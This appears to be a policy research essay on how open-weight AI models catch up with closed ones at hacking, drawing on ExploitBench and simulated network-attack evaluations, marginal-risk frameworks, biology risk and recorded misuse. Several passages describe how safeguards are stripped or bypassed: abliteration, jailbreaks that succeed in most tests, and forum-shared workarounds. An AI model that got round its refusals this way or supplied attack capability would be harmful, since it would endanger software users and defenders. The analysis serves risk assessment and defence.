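*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) estimates a model's general ability, then uses that estimate to predict its score on a particular agent benchmark. One measure of general ability it considers accounts for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. This is useful for forecasting typical performance, but the remaining 20% is large enough that performance on one skill could still differ greatly from the forecast.

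The most precise forecasts come from looking inside small models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. A simpler mechanism, which looks back at the preceding word or symbol, forms first. Across 30 identically configured models, the time at which this mechanism formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models acquired induction. It typically gave warning about 15% of the training run in advance. But in an artificial language designed to make the simpler mechanism useful by itself, its formation gave false alarms in all ten runs where the model could not acquire induction, while a stricter rule that combined several signs gave none.

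This method works only if researchers already understand the skill's precursors and someone tracks the model during training. Outsiders usually see only the finished weights, so they could use the method only if the developer also shared versions saved during training.

### How Kimi K3's hacking results depend on the measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test AI models, evaluated Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Their evaluation used two tests that can be scored by either partial progress or complete success (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

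ExploitBench uses 41 known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. As Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, explain, the model receives the vulnerable program and the patch that fixed it, and then tries to build an attack. Automatic checks award up to 16 "flags" in five groups:

- Two flags for running the faulty code.
- Three for triggering the bug.
- Four for gaining control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that is meant to contain attacks.
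- Five for escaping the sandbox.
- Two for taking over the program, the last of which requires the model to run code of its choice.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: share of flags | 24% | 32% | 76% |
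| ExploitBench: bugs where the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Network attack: average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attack: completed attempts | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 was a solid improvement on GLM-5.2 by share of flags and by average step. It showed no improvement on ExploitBench when only the most serious outcome is counted. It seems to have been the first open-weight model to finish the network attack, which sounds like a sudden breakthrough.

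CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the average score on ExploitBench is the percentage of available flags a model earns, so K3's 32% does not mean that it successfully attacked a third of the bugs. If all 16 flags were available for every bug, a model could score 56% without escaping the sandbox.

Lee and Brumley's own tests, from May, show that an all-or-nothing score can hide differences in partial progress. In their main test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 bugs, while none of the eight public models did so on any, so a pass/fail benchmark would have given all eight zero. Yet Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 of the bugs without ever gaining control over memory, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control on 16, and GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox on two.

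Their results also suggest how a large jump could happen. Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox on 21 bugs and then ran its own code on 18 of them. Once a model can escape the sandbox, the last stage may follow quickly, so the number of complete attacks could rise from zero to a large number in one release. Open-weight models soon rose above zero. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, announced a month after K3, could build complete attacks on its own.

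#### Are the network attack's steps equally hard?

If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the formula for long tasks would convert an average of 17 completed steps into a success rate of about 96% per step and a 25% chance of finishing. K3 finished 10% of the time. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of ten attempts (30%), while the formula gives 46%. For an average of 28.5 steps, the formula gives 80%, while the best models finished 60% and 70% of their attempts.

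Ten attempts are too few to judge any one model, but all these results fall below the formula's predictions, probably because some later steps are harder than the early ones. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The average number of steps completed is therefore also an imperfect measure of progress, because getting from step 11 to step 17 may take much more skill than getting from step 5 to step 11.

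#### How much can the test establish?

K3's single completed attack is weak evidence of a jump. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts in about a third of such tests, so K3 could easily have scored zero. GLM-5.2 could also have a low success rate and still have failed all ten attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, only one fewer than K3, and never finished. The zero on ExploitBench is uncertain too. A model with a 2% chance of completing an attack on each bug would have a 44% chance of completing none across 41 bugs.

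The eight-point gain on ExploitBench is more reliable, although its exact size depends on the test setup. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's earlier report, three points lower than in the joint evaluation.

UK AISI / CAISI called their results preliminary and ran only a selection of tests, because of how K3 was hosted. They switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so ordinary users would have got less help from those models than the testers did. AISI also thinks its usual setup slightly underestimates open-weight models, because AISI doesn't tune it to each one.

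The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because K3 started with access, a route to the target was certain to exist, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. ExploitBench gives the model a known bug, so it doesn't test whether the model can find one. It also leaves out the work of making an attack reliable on other people's computers.

The results don't explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot spent less effort on these skills.

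### When is all-or-nothing scoring the right choice?

All-or-nothing scoring is right when the benefit or harm depends on completing the whole task. If a criminal uses a model to steal a company's database and the model stops one step short, the criminal gets no data. A program that almost compiles is useless until someone fixes it. For such tasks, a smooth rise in the average number of steps completed can make a model that doesn't yet finish look more useful or dangerous than it is.

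Partial scores matter more when a person can take over from the model. An expert attacker might need help with only one difficult stage, and a list of stolen passwords can be valuable even if the rest of the attack fails. Partial scores also show which models are getting close to a complete attack, so they are more useful for early warning.

The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so many people could afford repeated attempts. On a defended network, though, an early failure could alert the defenders and make later attempts harder. A company that wants an AI agent to work unattended, by contrast, needs the first attempt to succeed nearly every time.

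## Has the risk from open-weight models risen in steps?

Open-weight models became much better at attacking software in the summer of 2026, and most of the gain came with one release, GLM-5.3. Nobody has yet documented a matching rise in harm. Harm doesn't always rise with the models' skill, because it also depends on what attackers can already do and how good their targets' defences are.

### What developers lose control of

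To limit misuse, the developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, run separate filters on questions and answers, and watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. Only the refusal training goes out with the weights, and users can undo it. CAISI names one method, abliteration, which edits a model so that it stops refusing. Nobody else can monitor a copy that someone runs on their own computers.

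CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place for its tests and found the protection uneven. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, saw no refusals on its own cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the same test on it.

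Z.ai added more safeguards to GLM-5.3, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Baptista and Chen reported that critics say such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, so the comparison deserves some caution, but GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also showed little resistance in government tests.

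Users can get around the safeguards of closed models too. According to The Next Web, researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request, for both xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can still fix their models.

Attackers get nearly all of an open-weight model's ability but only part of a closed model's. Risk can therefore jump on the day an open-weight model reaches a level that closed models reached months earlier, even though the best available AI has not improved.

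### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. This is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or with older tools such as search engines. Their framework has six questions:

1. What is the threat, and who would carry it out?
2. How large is the risk without open models?
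3. What defences already exist?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to the risk?
5. How easily could people defend against the addition?
6. What assumptions and uncertainties does the answer depend on?

They found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps. In their own two examples, the marginal risk from automatic detection of software flaws looked low, partly because defenders could use the same tools, but open image models added considerably to the problem of fake sexual images of real people.

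The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same idea in its 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, and it advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. It also cautioned that publishing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones already exist.

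Marginal risk is a good measure for a single decision but a poor one for a long series of them. In an invented example, a gang succeeds in 2% of its attacks. Ten open-weight releases each raise that rate by one percentage point, and a regulator objects only to increases of more than two points. Every release passes, but together they raise the gang's success rate to 12%, an increase five times the largest the regulator would have accepted in one step.

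Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2023, would show the total increase in risk, which a government needs to know to decide how much to spend on defence. To decide whether to object to a particular model, it needs to compare that model with the last release. If ten models each added one point of risk, withholding the tenth would prevent only one point, although comparing it with the fixed baseline would show an increase of ten.

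Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI compared its risks with those of existing open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and it improved on existing open-weight models only slightly in biology. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. The test was more thorough than most because it covered what users might do with the weights. It could not account for later training methods, though, and the next developer could use gpt-oss as the baseline for its own comparison.

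The answer also depends on who can use the best closed models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic both make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of building attacks. This keeps those models away from many attackers, but it raises the marginal risk of publishing an equally capable open-weight model, because those attackers could not easily get the same capability elsewhere.

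### How far behind are open-weight models at hacking?

AISI, the UK government's testing body, published its first public estimate of the cyber lag in July 2026. It tested models on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen of the tasks need only a technical background, and eight normally require more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

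At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested whether models could carry out long attacks on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leader in cyber skills even then. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long task rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

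AISI's overall estimate of a lag of 4 to 7 months combines two kinds of test. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

Other estimates are similar. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, based on several cyber benchmarks combined. According to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a study using 291 tasks, with time estimates checked by ten professional hackers, found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its Cyber ECI, a version of its capability index built from cyber benchmarks.

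| Open-weight model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Several, January to September 2025 | Internal UK government tests | 6 to 10 |
| GLM-5 | 291 tasks with human time estimates | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Simulated networks | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber benchmarks | About 4 |
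| GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 |

AISI and Epoch AI measured different things, so their numbers are not enough to conclude that the lag shrank until July and then grew again. More than half of AISI's short tasks suit people with at most three years of experience, while Epoch AI's index consists mostly of tests in which models build attacks. AISI's own estimates for the same model differed by nearly three months depending on the type of test, so a gap of two or three months between the two organisations' estimates could appear even if the lag had not changed.

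A recent jump by closed models makes the measurement even more sensitive to small differences in score. If the top closed-model score was 50 points in February and jumped to 70 in April, an open-weight model that scored 69 in September would surpass February's level but not April's, so it would count as seven months behind. A score of 70 would put it five months behind.

The gap shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 months in AISI's own estimates. This is better evidence because one organisation did all the testing, but the newer estimate is based on only two open-weight models.

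Claims that open-weight models have already caught up usually come from narrower tests. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. But CAISI found a large gap in building attacks. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available flags, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5. Both results can be right because finding a flaw and turning it into an attack are different skills.

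### Cyber skills do not follow the general index

Cyber skills and general ability have often jumped at different times. In December 2025, CAISI published scores for several open-weight models on two older tests. CVE-Bench tests whether models can attack known flaws in web applications, and Cybench is a set of problems from hacking competitions.

| Model | Released | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
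| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May update) | May 2025 | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| gpt-oss | Aug 2025 | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | Aug 2025 | 65.6% | 73.5% |

The original R1 produced the largest step in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its May update added only 2.3 points to the index but more than doubled the model's Cybench score. On CVE-Bench, the open-weight record rose in three fairly even steps of six to nine points. On Cybench, it rose by 19 points, then by 14, and then did not change.

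The same thing happened in 2026. Kimi K3 made the second-largest step in the ECI but gained only modestly on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 tied K3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but scored far higher on ExploitBench. Someone who followed only general scores would have expected the big change in hacking ability to come with K3 in July, but it came a month later with GLM-5.3, from a different company.

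### The jump of April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed since it began testing in 2023. These jumps are a good test of whether open-weight models repeat a sudden advance by closed ones.

The size of the jump was initially unclear because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at building attacks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Newer tests such as ExploitBench revealed the difference. On the Cyber ECI, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend from early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

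Part of the rise came earlier. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Opus 4.6, released in February, as a notable jump in its own right.

Open-weight models took about four months to come close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. CAISI had measured 57% for Mythos Preview and 41% for GPT-5.5. The best open-weight score rose from 24% in June (GLM-5.2) to 32% in July (Kimi K3) and 54% in August (GLM-5.3). Open-weight models therefore closed most of the gap in two steps within two months, and GLM-5.3 accounted for nearly three-quarters of the gain. The comparison is inexact because Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 itself.

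Anthropic's results suggest the same. According to Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

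In July, AISI warned that GLM-5.2's results did not predict whether future open-weight models would repeat the April jumps. A model announced in August did repeat them in this one skill.

The evidence for a full match is weaker. Epoch AI's estimated lag of six to seven months, counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, gives January or February, before either of the April models. Long attacks also remain harder for open-weight models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's set of long attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some early in 2026, and K3 solved some in the summer. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), Irregular reported in October that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13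 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result from an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

By December, open-weight models had roughly matched the April version of Mythos Preview at building attacks on known bugs, but probably not across the full range of cyber skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, may have narrowed the remaining gap.

Closed models had also improved. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed a second network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

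### Biology

Researchers know much less about biological risk. A cyber evaluator can let a model attack a simulated network and count the successes, but nobody can safely let people try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. Evaluators instead ask knowledge questions, set harmless planning or laboratory tasks, or count how often a model answers sensitive requests.

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology as well as cyber tasks and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, The Next Web reported. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either legitimate research or weapons work.

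CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed wrong answer would count as much as a useful one. The result is therefore evidence that GLM-5.2 will answer such questions, but not that it can answer them correctly.

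An older Chinese assessment, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covers more models. It sorted them into green, yellow and red zones, where yellow calls for stronger precautions and controlled release. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone. It added that stronger claims would need detailed study of how someone might cause harm.

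Three leading closed developers took extra precautions in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models might help someone create biological weapons. If open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year in biology, as they do in general, the best of them had probably reached that level of ability by mid-2026, without the extra safeguards. But this estimate is inferred from the general lag, and failing to rule out a danger is much weaker evidence than finding one.

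None of these results can establish whether biological risk rose gradually or in a step. That would take scores from the same test for many successive models, and preferably trials comparing people with and without a model's help. Even a large jump in test scores might mean little added risk if the main obstacles are materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill.

### Recorded misuse

Few serious cases of misuse of open-weight language models are publicly known, and they do not cluster around major releases. In 2023, the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals whose seller said it was based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to generate commands to run on infected computers. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian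 military intelligence group. The Qwen model was eight months old and had never had the highest ECI score among open-weight models.

In both cases the attackers used an older model that was good enough for a simple job. Misuse may therefore rise gradually for years after a release as criminals learn what a model can do, even if the release was a large step.

Within days of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language hacker forums were sharing ways to bypass its safeguards, according to ThreatCluster's *Open-Weight AI Model GLM-5.2 Sparks Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). This is evidence of interest, but not of successful attacks. Blog Donweb, citing an article by Nathan Lambert, reported that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights. Lambert argued that this weakened the case for banning open models.

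Lambert's observation counts against predictions of an immediate, obvious wave of attacks, but it is weak evidence about anything slower. Victims may not discover a break-in for months, and investigators can rarely tell which model helped write a piece of code. Developers of closed models can check their own records for misuse. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about 30 organisations. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, probably nobody would have known which model it used. The public record therefore probably understates the misuse of open-weight models compared with closed ones.

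### Does the lag give defenders time?

AISI sees the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally capable open-weight model. Anthropic tried to create such a head start with Project Glasswing, which gave trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after the project began.

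Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing open-weight models, thinks open models also help defenders after release. The company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. The Next Web reported Delangue's argument that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai makes a related argument about fairness, saying it wants small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced defensive tools instead of leaving control with a few closed-model companies.

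Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue's view is overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Papadatos argues that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Both sides are partly right, because the time a defender gains depends on how quickly that defender can act:

time to spare = lag − wait for access − time to repair the software − time to install the repair

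Suppose open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, and a software maker waits one month for access to a closed model, then needs two more to find and fix the flaws in its software. A customer that installs updates within two weeks is safe two and a half months before the open-weight model arrives, but a hospital that needs six months to test new software on its equipment remains vulnerable for three months after.

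Publishing a fix can also create a new danger, because the changed code reveals the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported in June that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into working attacks in hours instead of weeks. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could do something similar, for roughly $1,000 per attack, with security fixes for a widely used browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. Every later fix can start a new race between attackers and the people installing it, however long the original lag was. The most useful response is probably to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it, which large software companies can do much more easily than hospitals.

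The argument about small security teams is stronger before an open-weight release than after. IAPS notes that Glasswing was limited to a few major companies. Most small teams therefore had no early access and benefited only from the repairs those companies made. An open-weight release gives small teams the model itself, but attackers get it on the same day.

It may not matter much whether open-weight progress comes in small or large steps for institutions that are slow to update their defences. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came out within about ten weeks. A company that updates its defences every week can respond to each model separately, but a hospital that updates twice a year has to face the combined gain from all three.
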